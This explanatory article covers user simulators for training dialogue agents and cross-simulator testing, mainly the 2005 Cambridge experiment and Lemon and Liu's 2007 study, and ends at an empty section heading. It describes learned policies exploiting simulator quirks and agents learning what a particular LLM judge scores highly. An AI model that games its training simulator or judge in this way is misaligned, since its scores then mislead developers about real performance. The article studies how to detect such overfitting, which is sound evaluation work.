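# Cross-simulator testing and dialogue policies overfit to one user simulator

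## What is a user simulator, and why are dialogue agents trained against one?

A user simulator is a program that produces the user's side of a conversation. Developers of conversational agents, from the telephone booking systems of the 1990s to today's customer-service chatbots, have used simulators to run thousands of practice conversations that they could never have staged with people. An agent trained this way can learn habits that work only with its simulator. Cross-simulator testing checks for such habits by pairing the trained agent with a different simulator and measuring how the agent's score changes.

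Most of the research concerns task-oriented dialogue, in which a system helps a user complete a task in a particular domain. Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems*, contrast it with open-ended chat, where the aim is to keep the user engaged. A common example is booking a flight, where the system needs the city of origin, destination, date and time before it can look for a ticket. Researchers call each of these facts a slot, and much of the conversation consists of filling slots and checking that their values are correct.

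The system still has choices to make. It can open with a general offer of help or ask for one slot at a time. When it hears "New York", it can ask whether that is correct, or it can include the check in its next question ("What day are you flying to New York?"), which saves a turn but makes a mishearing harder to repair. The dialogue policy is the part of the agent that makes these choices, picking the next action or reply based on the conversation so far. In older systems, the policy sits between one component that interprets the user's words and another that phrases the reply. In an agent built on a large language model, one model usually does all three jobs, and its actions are whole messages and calls to software tools.

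### A booking as a decision process

For a long time, engineers wrote dialogue policies by hand. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour the actions that lead to more reward. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), made this possible for dialogue by describing it as a Markov decision process. Such a process has states, actions, a reward, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

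For the flight booking, the state can be a record of the four slots. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes the usual shortcut of ignoring the actual city or date and recording only whether each slot is unknown, known or confirmed. Four slots then give 3⁴ = 81 states. The actions include "ask for the date", "confirm the destination" and "close the booking". The reward is typically a small penalty for every turn and a large bonus for a completed booking, so the agent learns to complete bookings quickly. A simpler measure is the success rate, the fraction of conversations that succeed. In the movie-ticket system from *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016), a conversation succeeds if the agent answers all the user's questions and books the right tickets within a limited number of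 turns.

What happens after the agent acts depends on what the user replies. Writing u for the reply, the transition probability splits in two:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ p(u | s, a) · p(s′ | s, a, u)

The first factor is the user, and the second is bookkeeping plus any speech recognition errors. For the learner, the user is therefore the environment, much as the board and the opponent are in chess. A user simulator is a program that supplies the first factor. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the simulator's task in nearly the same terms, as modelling the probability of the next utterance given the conversation so far and some context about the speaker.

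A small invented example shows how much hangs on that factor. Suppose the agent knows both cities and still needs the date and the time. Each agent turn costs 1 point and a completed booking earns 20. If users always answer a single question, the agent can ask for the date, ask for the time and then book, which takes three turns and yields 17 points. Or it can ask for both at once. With probability p the user gives both, and the agent books on its second turn for 18 points. Otherwise the user gets muddled and gives neither, and the agent has to fall back on single questions and ends with 16. The double question is therefore worth

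18p + 16(1 − p) = 16 + 2p

on average, which beats 17 only if p is above one half. Nothing about flights or booking software settles which policy is better. It turns on p, a fact about users.

Nobody tells the learner what p is. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms for the job, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, its running estimate of the total reward that will follow. After each exchange it nudges one entry towards what has just happened:

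Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that the user's reply led to, α sets the size of the update, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry in the table, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. After enough conversations, the table fairly accurately reflects the p of whoever supplied the replies.

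Language-model agents are trained in much the same way, but with different components. The state becomes the full transcript, and millions or billions of network weights replace the table. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and then makes the replies from the better attempts more likely. The reward often comes from an automatic check at the end of the conversation. τ-bench, for example, is a widely used set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a conversation succeeds if the agent leaves the company's database in exactly the correct final state and its messages contain the information the user needed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes the benchmark as a loop that connects a language model playing the user, an agent with tools, and this automatic reward.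 An experimenter can replace the simulated user with people and leave the agent and the reward unchanged.

### Why real users and recorded conversations fall short

Dialogue agents could learn by talking to real people, but they may need too many conversations for this to be practical. Some policy-learning methods of the early 2010s needed on the order of 100,000 conversations to train a single policy. At three minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of people's time, much of it spent talking to early versions of the agent that act almost at random. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with video games and Go, where the environment is software and another round costs almost nothing.

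A company with enough customers can train on real users instead of a simulator. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding-tool company Cursor trains its Composer model on the reactions of live users, collecting billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction per round and shipping a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor does this because the person is much harder to simulate than the computer, and any simulated user introduces some modelling error. But Composer was already a competent product before this training began, and developers train such models mainly in simulated coding environments. Few research groups have that many users or a competent model to start from.

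One can also estimate the transition probabilities from recorded conversations, by counting how often action a in state s led to state s′, and then compute the best policy without any further conversation. Several groups did this between about 1998 and 2002. One problem was that the collections of recordings were small. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) used the DARPA Communicator collection of travel-booking calls, which had 697 dialogues, while even trivial problems can have more than 100,000 combinations of state and action.

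More recordings would ease that problem, but a corpus would still cover only what the recorded systems did. If none of them ever asked for the date and the time together, the count for that action is zero and p can't be estimated from the corpus. Training the agent to imitate the recordings does no better, because it recovers the most common strategy, and the recordings may not include the best one.

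A two-step method therefore became standard. Researchers first fit a model of the user to the recorded conversations, then train the agent by having it talk to the model for as long as needed. The model is useful because it can reply to any question, including those that no recorded system asked. But when the agent tries something new, the model's replies are extrapolated from the recorded conversations.

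### The families of simulator

The earliest statistical simulators generate dialogue acts, such as "give destination", without wording them as sentences. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the simplest in 1997, a bigram model in which the probability of the user's next act depends only on the system's last act. Because the model ignores earlier turns, a simulated traveller may be flying from New York in one turn and to New York in the next. The same three researchers then restricted the replies to those that make sense after a given question, and in 2004 Olivier Pietquin made the probabilities depend on a goal, so that the traveller's acts are consistent with one trip.

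An agenda-based simulator behaves consistently because it follows hand-written rules. The one that Li and colleagues built for movie tickets starts each conversation by drawing a goal, which lists the user's constraints (the film, the theatre, the number of people) and the things the user wants to find out. It keeps the user's pending actions on a stack, and rules add and remove items as the agent replies. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) describes this design as transparent, because one can see why the simulated user did what it did, but lists as a drawback that somebody has to write down the domain knowledge. A neural simulator instead learns user behaviour directly from a corpus, so nobody has to write the rules, but it needs a lot of data and its behaviour is harder to inspect.

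A role-playing simulator is a general language model prompted to act as a user, so it needs no dialogue data of its own. In the *UserSimCRS v2* (2025) toolkit, the prompt contains a description of the task, what the user is looking for, the conversation so far and, optionally, a persona. One version first asks the model, in a separate prompt, whether the user would continue the conversation. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) finds that fine-tuned user models, which are language models trained further on what real users wrote, come closer to human behaviour than assistant models told to play a user. Role-playing is still easier to set up, and it is very common. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that developers now train and evaluate tool-using agents almost exclusively with strong simulated users who state every detail clearly, though real users often leave things out.

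### Training, tuning and testing

Ai (2009) named two uses for user simulators: generating conversations for a system to learn from, and standing in for people in evaluations. When discussing overfitting, it helps to separate three uses.

In training, simulated conversations change the policy itself, through either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on the transcripts. In tuning, the developer uses simulated scores to choose a prompt, a setting, or a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). In testing, the developer reports the simulated score and should not change the agent in response to it.

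Tuning can fit an agent to a simulator even without a learning algorithm, which makes it easy to overlook. A developer who writes twenty prompts and keeps the one with the best simulated score has done this, though less tightly than training would have. The term "training simulator" therefore covers any simulator used for training or tuning. A held-out simulator is one that played no part in training, tuning or choosing the agent.

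Holding out tasks is a different and much more familiar precaution. Bao and colleagues, for instance, choose their checkpoints on separate validation tasks, but one language model, gpt-oss-120b, plays the user throughout their main experiments. They vary how much of the simulated user's replies reaches the agent. Testing on new tasks with the same simulated user can show whether the agent has done more than memorize its training bookings, but not whether it can handle a different user.

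For years, the standard practice was a matched test, in which a dialogue agent is tested on the same simulator it was trained on. Schatzmann and colleagues' 2006 survey called this "somewhat questionable" because it cannot detect a strategy that merely fits one type of user model. Some researchers fitted the test simulator to a separate portion of the corpus, but it was still the same type of model, so the problem remained.

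In the booking example, suppose the simulator answers double questions 90% of the time, but real callers do so only 30% of the time. The agent learns to ask double questions and scores 17.8 points in the matched test, compared with 17 for the agent that asks one thing at a time. With real callers, the double-question agent scores 16.6, which is below 17. Running ten times as many matched conversations would only give a more precise estimate of the 17.8.

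An agent overfits to a simulator when it raises its score with that simulator through behaviour that does not help, or that hurts, with other users. Much of what an agent learns in simulation is useful more widely. Asking for a missing date, for example, helps with almost any user. A matched test, which uses the training simulator, counts both kinds of gain in one score. Li and colleagues warned that if they replaced their rules with a simulator learned from data, an agent could learn to turn the simulator's errors into false successes, making the agent's measured quality "misleadingly high". To separate the two kinds of gain, a tester needs a user whose quirks the agent has had no chance to learn. In 2005 a group at Cambridge tried the easiest option, another simulator.

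## What did the first cross-simulator experiment find in 2005?

Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues at Cambridge trained three dialogue policies, each with a different user simulator, and then tested every policy with every simulator. They called this cross-model evaluation in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005). They kept the task, the learning algorithm and the recordings used to build the simulators the same, so differences between the policies come from the choice of simulator.

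### One task and three simulators

The task was the four-slot flight booking described above, which has 81 states. In each turn, the agent could do one of four things with each slot: request it, confirm it explicitly with a direct question, confirm it implicitly by mentioning the value in passing, or leave it out. That makes 4⁴ = 256 combinations. The researchers removed the one that leaves out every slot and added hanging up, which kept the total at 256 actions and gave 81 × 256 = 20,736 state-action pairs.

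They then blocked the pointless state-action pairs. The agent could not confirm a value it didn't have, request one it already had, or go back to a slot it had confirmed. This left two options for an unknown slot, three for a known slot and one for a confirmed slot, which cut the table to at most (2 + 3 + 1)⁴ = 1,296 pairs. The agent still had to learn when to confirm, whether to confirm explicitly or implicitly, and how many slots to handle in one turn.

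All three simulators learned from the same 697 travel calls, which 97 people had made to four handcrafted systems. The Bigram simulator bases each reply only on the system's last act. The Levin simulator works from a list of expected replies. After a request, for example, it has one probability that the user supplies the requested slot and others for how many extra slots the user volunteers. The Pietquin simulator adds a goal, a rough memory of what the user has already said, and a rough measure of satisfaction.

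A companion study by Schatzmann and colleagues gave reason to think the Bigram simulator was worse than the others before anyone trained a policy on it. They fed each simulator the system's side of held-out calls and compared its replies with what the callers had actually done. Only 18% of the Bigram simulator's acts matched the caller's, compared with 38% for Levin and 40% for Pietquin. Even 40% is low, but the measure is strict because it counts a sensible reply as wrong if the caller said something else.

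The simulators learned from the speech recogniser's output, so the simulated users' behaviour includes recognition errors. (Lemon and Liu (2007) later treated recognition noise and the simulator as separate conditions in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*.) Each policy then trained for 100,000 cycles of Q-learning, with a reward of -1 for each system action and +20 once all four slots were filled and confirmed. Training for 1,000,000 cycles changed none of the policies, which rules out incomplete training as an explanation for the results.

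### The matched scores and the cross-simulator scores

For testing, the researchers used a different score, from Henderson, Lemon and Georgila's *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data* (2005). A conversation earns 25 points for each slot the agent fills and another 25 for each slot it confirms, and loses 1 point per system action. The reasoning is that a confirmed value is about twice as likely to be correct as an unconfirmed one. The score also works on recorded calls, which allows a comparison with the four handcrafted systems.

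In the matched test, all three learned policies beat all four handcrafted systems. The lowest-scoring learned policy, Bigram, averaged 129.9 over 100 simulated conversations, while the best handcrafted system, from the company BBN, averaged 108.2. By the standards of the time, this was a success for all three simulators.

The handcrafted baseline's score is uncertain. Henderson and colleagues applied the same formula to what appear to be the same 79 BBN calls, also stopping at the first flight offer, and got 83.2. The score depends on which slots the annotation marks as filled or confirmed, and *User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Georgila, Henderson and Lemon, 2006) later described the annotation of these 697 calls as preliminary. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons between simulated conversations.

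The Levin and Pietquin policies scored clearly higher in their matched tests than the Bigram policy did in its own. Schatzmann and colleagues read this as a sign that a more sophisticated simulator produces a better policy. As support, they cited the learner's own estimates of total reward at the start of a conversation, which were 9.01 for Pietquin, 7.43 for Levin and 4.64 for Bigram. Under the discount they used (γ = 0.9), 9.01 is about what an agent would earn by always finishing in five turns, and 4.64 corresponds to seven or eight turns. But the estimates, like the test scores, come from the training simulators. A simulated user who is easier to deal with would raise both without any improvement in the policy, so the matched results can't show whether the more sophisticated simulators produced better policies.

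The cross-simulator test gives better evidence. When the Bigram policy was tested with the Pietquin simulator, its average score fell from 129.9 to 62.9, well below the good handcrafted systems. It also did badly with the Levin simulator. But the Levin and Pietquin policies still did well with the Bigram simulator, where the differences between the three policies' scores were not statistically significant.

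One hundred conversations per pairing is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the Bigram policy's score fell sharply. The fall of 67 points is more than four times its standard error, which is about 15.5 based on the paper's standard errors of 6.0 and 14.3. The sample is much less adequate for showing that policies perform equally well. If each average on the Bigram simulator has a standard error of about 6, the test would usually miss a 15-point difference between two policies.

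### How the Bigram policy got stuck

The Bigram policy misuses implicit confirmation. In many states it only repeats the values it has heard, without requesting another slot or asking whether the values are right in that turn.

The Bigram simulator picks up this habit because it learns from single pairs of acts, one by the system and one by the user. Handcrafted systems typically attach an implicit confirmation to a question about another slot, such as the date, and the caller replies with a date. The simulator treats that reply as a response to the confirmation as well as to the question. It assumes that every system act draws a user act, so it cannot represent a caller who hears a confirmation and says nothing. The simulator also produces far too many acts per turn, which Schatzmann and colleagues traced to the same assumption.

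During training, the agent occasionally tries a turn that contains only an implicit confirmation. The simulator responds, the slot becomes confirmed, and the value for that action in the agent's table increases. After enough repetitions, the agent prefers that action.

The Levin and Pietquin simulators are much less likely to respond to such a turn, especially when the value is correct. A caller who is leaving from Boston may see no need to answer "You're leaving from Boston". In this experiment a slot evidently stayed unconfirmed until the user responded, so silence leaves the state unchanged. Since the policy is a fixed table from states to actions, the agent repeats the statement. It keeps no count of failed attempts that might prompt it to ask outright. If the simulator responds with probability q each time, the agent needs 1/q turns on average to get a response. With invented values,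 that is two turns when q is 0.5 and twenty when q is 0.05.

The paper attributes the low score to these wasted turns, "several" at a time. At 1 point per turn, several turns don't add up to 67 points. Either some conversations got stuck for very long, or simulated callers hung up before the agent had confirmed their slots, losing 25 points per slot. The paper does not break the loss down, but the spread of the scores suggests long loops. A standard error of 14.3 over 100 conversations implies a standard deviation of about 143. With an average of 63 and a maximum just under 200, the scores can only vary that much if some conversations ended at around −90 or lower. Only length can push this score below zero, so those conversations must have lasted at least about 90 turns.

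Silence after an implicit confirmation is also very common in the recorded calls, so this fault would probably have shown up with real callers. It depends partly on how the agent interprets silence. An agent that took silence as consent would escape the loop, and the same policy would look much better with the Pietquin simulator.

### Do policies from better simulators carry over?

Schatzmann and colleagues concluded from the other half of the results that a policy trained on a good simulator generalises to other types of simulator. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence against the Bigram policy.

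The Levin and Pietquin policies still performed well with the Bigram simulator, but this is fairly weak evidence that they are good policies. The Bigram simulator responds to nearly everything, including turns that other simulated users don't answer, so a policy that asks clear questions and confirms explicitly is unlikely to do badly with it. All three policies scored similarly with the Bigram simulator, which suggests that it doesn't distinguish well between policies.

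The Levin and Pietquin simulators are similar, which makes transferring a policy between them an easier test. Pietquin built his simulator by extending Levin's, and in the companion study their replies matched real callers' at nearly the same rate. Both also tend to stay silent after a bare confirmation. For catching exploits, the experiment's three simulators were therefore closer to two independent ones.

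The group repeated the comparison on an extended dataset in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques for Reinforcement-Learning of Dialogue Management* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006). The Bigram policy again did well on the simulator it was trained on but failed on the others. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke of one set of runs. But the comparison used the same three kinds of simulator, so it could not test whether policies trained on good simulators transfer to a very different kind.

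### The question that no simulator penalised

All three learned policies open the conversation by asking for all four slots at once. Over the whole conversation, they request an average of more than 90% of the unknown slots in each state, while the handcrafted systems request between 24% and 43%. The 2006 survey gives an example of such a dialogue with two more slots added. The system asks in one turn where the caller is flying from and to, on what date, at what time, with which airline, and whether in a window or an aisle seat. The simulated user answers all six questions in order.

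The formulas behind the simulators make this behaviour profitable. The Levin simulator, for instance, uses

P(provide slot A | request for slot A)

and the number of other requests in the same turn appears nowhere in it. The Pietquin simulator adds the user's goal to the condition, and the Bigram simulator likewise looks at one system act at a time. Suppose this probability is p for every slot. Asking for one slot then fills p slots per turn on average, and asking for four fills 4p. An extra request never makes the user less likely to answer the others, so asking for everything is always the quickest way to fill the slots.

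The test score gives no reason for caution either. Henderson and colleagues put its maximum at 198, which a system can reach by asking for all the information in one turn and then offering a flight. That would be excellent service if callers really did answer such questions, but their failures to answer affect the score only if the simulator reproduces them.

Replacing one simulator with another therefore could not expose the problem. The four-slot opening saves turns in every pairing, including those where the Bigram policy fails for its other reason. A cross-simulator test can reveal an exploit only if the two simulators respond to it differently, and here all three have the same gap. They were also trained on the same calls, which provided little data on how users respond to four requests at once.

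Schatzmann and colleagues found the problem by counting how many unknown slots each policy requested, comparing the counts with those of the handcrafted systems, and checking the opening moves by hand. They concluded that the policies scored well at least partly because the simulated users were far too cooperative.

Nobody tested these policies on callers, so how much worse they would have made the calls is unknown. The researchers expected more recognition errors, more misunderstandings and more people hanging up. The 2006 survey cites earlier work in which systems that asked one precise question at a time often did better on noisy lines than systems that let callers say several things at once. That work makes the expectation reasonable, although none of those systems opened with a list of questions like this one.

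### A check against recorded calls

Since simulators could mislead in this way, the researchers also tried to judge the policies on real conversations. They couldn't replay a recorded call with a different policy, because the caller had been responding to the original system. Instead, they checked whether calls went better when the system had happened to act more like the learned policy.

For each system action aᵢ in a recorded call, they looked up how the learned policy ranks that action in the same state. The action gets a similarity of 1 if it is the policy's top choice, ½ if it is the second choice, ⅓ if it is the third, and so on. The similarity of the whole call is the average over its n actions:

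Sim = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1/rank(aᵢ)

A call with three system actions that the policy ranks first, fourth and second would get a similarity of (1 + ¼ + ½)/3 ≈ 0.58. The researchers computed the correlation between similarity and score over 643 calls, excluding those that covered more than one flight. It was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for Bigram, which is the order one would hope for. Two other similarity measures also gave positive correlations, with the Pietquin policy highest each time.

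The paper reports the Bigram correlation as not significant at the 95% level because it is below 0.195. That threshold is wrong for this sample, because the critical value falls as the sample grows. A table from the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, gives 0.195 for 100 degrees of freedom (102 calls), 0.088 for 500 and 0.062 for 1,000. For 643 calls it is about 0.077, so the Bigram policy's 0.16 is roughly twice the value needed for significance. The researchers may have used a printed table that stops at 100 degrees of freedom, with 0.195 in the last row, such as the University of Salford's *Correlation coefficient significance table*.

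With the right threshold, all three policies pass. The check still ranks them in the expected order, but it doesn't justify singling out the Bigram policy as a failure, even though that policy's score halved with the Pietquin simulator. Similarity to the best policy is also only weakly related to score throughout. A correlation of 0.28 means that it accounts for about 8% of the variation.

Some of that 8% may have nothing to do with the policy. The four recorded systems differed in speech understanding as well as strategy, so a system that understood speech well and had a strategy slightly more similar to the policy's would produce a correlation by itself. Restricting the check to one system avoids this, and for the 132 calls to Carnegie Mellon's system the correlation with the Pietquin policy was much higher, at 0.58. But misheard words can also produce a correlation within a single system.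 They lower the score, and they can lead the system to request a slot that already has a (wrong) value, which the blocking rules kept the learned policies from doing. A call that is going badly can therefore look less similar to the policy, regardless of how good the policy is.

Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, liked the idea of using existing data but thought its main weakness was the choice of similarity measure, and that defining a good one could be a research topic of its own. Pietquin created the simulator that came out best. Schatzmann and colleagues were also fairly modest about the method, offering it as a cross-check that a policy is sensible and doesn't merely exploit the simulator's shortcomings.

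The paper's own results show that the correlation can't serve that purpose. The Pietquin policy had the highest correlation, but it also opens by asking for all four slots at once. The recorded systems asked for far fewer slots at a time, so the calls contain almost no information about how people would respond to that opening.

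## How is a cross-simulator test run, and how should its table be read?

Schatzmann and colleagues ran this test with three simulators, but it works with any number. The tester trains one agent on each simulator and keeps everything else the same, including the starting model and the amount of training. The tester then switches off learning and exploration and runs every agent with every simulator, recording an average score for each pair. Five simulators give five agents and 25 average scores.

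J(i, j) is the score of the agent trained on simulator i and tested on simulator j. If the rows are training simulators and the columns are test simulators, the matched tests J(1, 1), J(2, 2) and so on lie along the diagonal, and all the other cells are cross-simulator tests. Papers differ on the layout, so it helps to check it before comparing cells. Bao and colleagues put the training simulators in the rows, while Lemon and Liu put them in the columns, as do Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*.

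### Raw drop and transfer shortfall

The obvious way to measure an agent's loss is the raw drop:

raw drop = J(i, i) − J(i, j)

The raw drop is how much worse an agent does when it is tested with a simulator other than the one it trained with. It depends partly on the choice of simulators, because some simulated users are harder to serve than others. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran one fixed agent, built on GPT-5.5, on τ-bench with different programs playing the user. The agent succeeded about 84% of the time with the easiest simulator and about 48% with the hardest, compared with 63.6% with real people. An agent trained with the easiest simulator could therefore show a very large raw drop on the hardest one even if it had learned none of its training simulator's quirks.

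The transfer shortfall avoids this by comparing two agents with the same test simulator:

transfer shortfall = J(j, j) − J(i, j)

Here the visiting agent, trained on i, is compared with the native agent, which trained on j. Suh and colleagues follow the same rule when they read their own table. They compare assistants only under one test simulator, because cooperative simulators draw higher scores from every assistant. The two measures are related by

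raw drop = transfer shortfall + [J(i, i) − J(j, j)]

and the bracket, the difference between the two matched scores, mostly reflects how demanding the two simulators are.

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) uses the same two measures, which it calls source drop and target drop, and compares them over more than 14,000 domain shifts. A large source drop often came from moving to a harder domain. Bao and colleagues report both measures for their agents. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, their larger agent, trained with a user who states everything clearly, loses 12.7 points when the experimenters hide each sentence of the user's replies with probability 0.4. The agent trained under those conditions scores 2.0 points lower still, so the shortfall is −2.0 and there is no sign that the 12.7-point loss comes from overfitting to the clear user.

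The shortfall has a weakness of its own. A visiting agent can fall short because its training went badly in general, in which case it would do poorly with every simulator, including its own. Adding the shortfalls in both directions removes this effect:

J(i, i) + J(j, j) − J(i, j) − J(j, i)

The two raw drops add up to the same number. If each score were just the agent's general ability plus the simulator's easiness, the sum would be zero. A positive sum means the agents do better with their own simulators than ability and easiness can explain.

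### Four kinds of user in one table

Lemon and Liu's 2007 experiment shows how much the two measures can differ. Their agent had to collect three pieces of information. Its eight yes/no state variables gave 256 states, and it chose among five actions. The cooperative simulated user replied to each system act with probabilities estimated from the same collection of travel calls that the Cambridge group used. The uncooperative user picked at random from all possible dialogue acts, so it was as likely to stay silent as to answer. Lemon and Liu intended this user to mark one end of a range, not to be realistic.

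They combined each user with low or high speech recognition noise. The reward for a conversation was the percentage chance that the results shown to the user included what the user wanted, minus 5 points for each unit of length. In low noise, a confirmed slot was always correct, and a filled but unconfirmed slot had an 80% chance of being correct. Each of the four policies trained on about 8,000 conversations, and each cell below is an average over 1,000 test conversations.

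| Trained with | Cooperative, low noise | Cooperative, high noise | Uncooperative, low noise | Uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.66 | 49.64 | 23.67 | 9.99 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 74.72 | 50.08 | 27.84 | 14.40 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 54.86 | 21.07 | 37.62 | 8.93 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 54.48 | 25.36 | 39.37 | 10.22 |

In low noise, the cooperative-trained policy scores 73.66 with cooperative users and 23.67 with uncooperative users, a drop of 50 points. The policy trained with uncooperative users scores only 37.62 with them, so the cooperative-trained policy's shortfall is 13.95 points, less than a third of the drop. The other 36 points are the difference between the two policies' scores with the users they were trained on.

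The uncooperative-trained policy has a larger shortfall when it changes users. It scores 54.86 with cooperative users, 18.80 below the 73.66 of the policy trained with them, while the cooperative-trained policy's shortfall in the opposite direction is 13.95. The raw drop doesn't show this. It is negative, because cooperative users are easy to serve and the policy's score rises from 37.62 to 54.86 when it moves to them. A likely reason for the larger shortfall is that the uncooperative user's random replies don't depend on the question, so a policy trained with that user can't learn that asking for something makes the answer more likely.

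The contrast is larger at high noise. With uncooperative users, the policy trained on cooperative users scores 14.40, which is 4.18 points higher than the 10.22 scored by the policy trained on uncooperative users. With cooperative users, the policy trained on uncooperative users scores 25.36, which is 24.72 points lower than the 50.08 scored by the policy trained on cooperative users.

Lemon and Liu remark that policies trained on uncooperative users perform well with cooperative users, "but not vice versa". The raw scores fit this remark, since the uncooperative-trained policies score higher than the cooperative-trained ones when each is tested on the other type of user. But the shortfalls support the opposite conclusion at both noise levels. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the paper's observation that the policy trained with cooperative users in high noise is the best of the four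 in three of the four test conditions.

Percentages of the native score are not a sound defense of the remark, because zero has no special meaning in this reward. (When Lemon and Liu raised the length penalty to 20, even a learned policy averaged −37.68.) In low noise, the uncooperative-trained policy gets 74% of the native score with cooperative users, and the cooperative-trained policy gets 63% with uncooperative ones. Adding 100 points to every conversation would change these percentages but not the shortfalls. In high noise, the percentages lead to the same conclusion as the shortfalls.

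### How training in high noise could win in low noise

The table also shows that policies trained in high noise beat those trained in low noise when both are tested in low noise, by 1.06 points with cooperative users and 1.75 with uncooperative ones, with each policy tested on the kind of user it trained with. If training always found the best possible policy for its condition, no policy trained in another condition could score higher there. A negative shortfall therefore indicates that the native policy had not found the best behaviour available to it.

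High noise may make good behaviour easier to find. In this experiment, noise affects the reward by changing how likely a slot is to be correct. Suppose the agent has confirmed every slot but the last. In low noise, confirming it raises the chance of success from 80% to 100%, and if the extra length takes 5 points off the reward, the net gain is 15. In high noise, the same confirmation might raise the chance from 50% to 90%, for a net gain of 35 (these two percentages are invented). Confirming is right in both cases, but the learner has to detect the gain despite the variation between conversations. The number of conversations this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so in high noise the learner needs about a fifth as many. After the same amount of training, a learner trained in high noise may therefore have learned to confirm in more of the states it rarely visits,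 and it keeps the habit when the noise falls. If the noise is so low that confirming adds less to the reward than the extra length takes away, the habit would lower the reward.

Lemon and Liu did not test this explanation, and chance is another possible one. They report the two low-noise advantages as significant at the 5% level, but their significance tests compare the 1,000 test conversations, so they account for variation between conversations and not between training runs. The paper comes close to advising developers always to train in high noise, but two pairs of policies are weak evidence for that advice.

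Recent results with language-model agents are mixed. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that agents trained in noisy environments also improve on standard benchmarks, although its training mixes clean conversations with noisy ones. Bao and colleagues found the reverse on τ²-bench, where their larger agent succeeds on 47.1% of tasks with a fully audible user after training with the heavier masking, compared with 53.9% after training with the audible user. Hiding sentences removes information the agent needs, whereas Lemon and Liu's noise mainly made it riskier not to confirm that information.

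### Controls

A difference between two cells can come from several things besides the choice of training simulator. The one most often neglected is variation between training runs. Because exploration is random, the same set-up can produce noticeably different agents. Bao and colleagues trained one configuration three times and got success rates of 69.1%, 71.8% and 75.2% in the matched test, a spread of 6.1 points. One of their shortfalls, 5.7 points, was more than two standard errors from zero when they compared the agents task by task. But it was smaller than the spread between those three runs, and they did not treat it as a real effect. The only direct way to measure this variation is to train several times on each simulator with different random seeds.

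The number of test conversations matters too. For a success rate p over n independent conversations, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% success, 200 conversations give a 95% margin of error of about ±4 points. The raw drop and the shortfall are each the difference between two cells, so their margin is wider, at about ±6. Narrowing that to ±2 would take about 1,700 conversations per cell. Repeating the same few tasks helps less than this calculation implies, because conversations about one task tend to succeed or fail together. Bao and colleagues therefore count tasks rather than conversations when they calculate their errors. They also report that one trained agent scored 46.1% with an unmasked user in its first evaluation but 37.3% in each of two repeats, which eliminated the large lead suggested by the first result.

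Every simulator should work from the same user goals, because a simulator that generates its own bookings may produce easier ones. Fixed goals also let the tester compare two agents goal by goal, which removes some random variation. Suh and colleagues, for example, take the simulated users' intentions from a fixed set of held-out conversations with real people.

The reward also has to stay the same. It doesn't in Lemon and Liu's test, where the noise level changes what a filled slot is worth. Their policy trained with cooperative users in low noise loses 24 points when the noise goes up, but its shortfall in high noise is only 0.44, so nearly all of the loss comes from the harsher scoring.

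Scores at several points during training help to separate overfitting from a passing difference. In an exploratory study, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a smaller language model playing the user (gpt-oss-20b) and another with a larger one (gpt-oss-120b). After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the two agents scored the same when tested with the larger simulator, and the agent trained on the larger one was 3 points ahead with the smaller. The early scores fit overfitting, but they may have been chance, because there was only one training run per simulator and scores varied a lot between evaluations. If an agent were overfitting, its shortfall with the other simulator would probably grow during training while its score with its own simulator kept rising. The tester shouldn't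 pick the checkpoint with the best cross-simulator score, because the test simulator would then no longer be held out.

If a language model judges the conversations, the test should also use a judge that the agent wasn't trained with. An agent can learn what a particular judge scores highly, and the gain will show up in every column of the table. Suh and colleagues trained their assistants on scores from two judge models and used the same two judges for their cross-simulator table, although they used three different judges for a separate benchmark of real requests. All the assistants trained with those two judges, so much of the distortion should cancel in comparisons between assistants. It won't cancel completely if some training simulators gave the assistant more opportunity to learn what the judges score highly.

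A row for the untrained agent takes little work to add and helps show how much the simulators differ in difficulty. Suh and colleagues' starting assistant scores 68.5 out of 100 with their basic role-playing simulator and 60.9 with a fine-tuned user model. It had trained with neither, so the 7.6-point gap is a fair estimate of how much harder the fine-tuned model is for that assistant. The estimate may not hold for a trained assistant, which could be better at handling whatever makes one simulator difficult.

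### Simulators that are too alike

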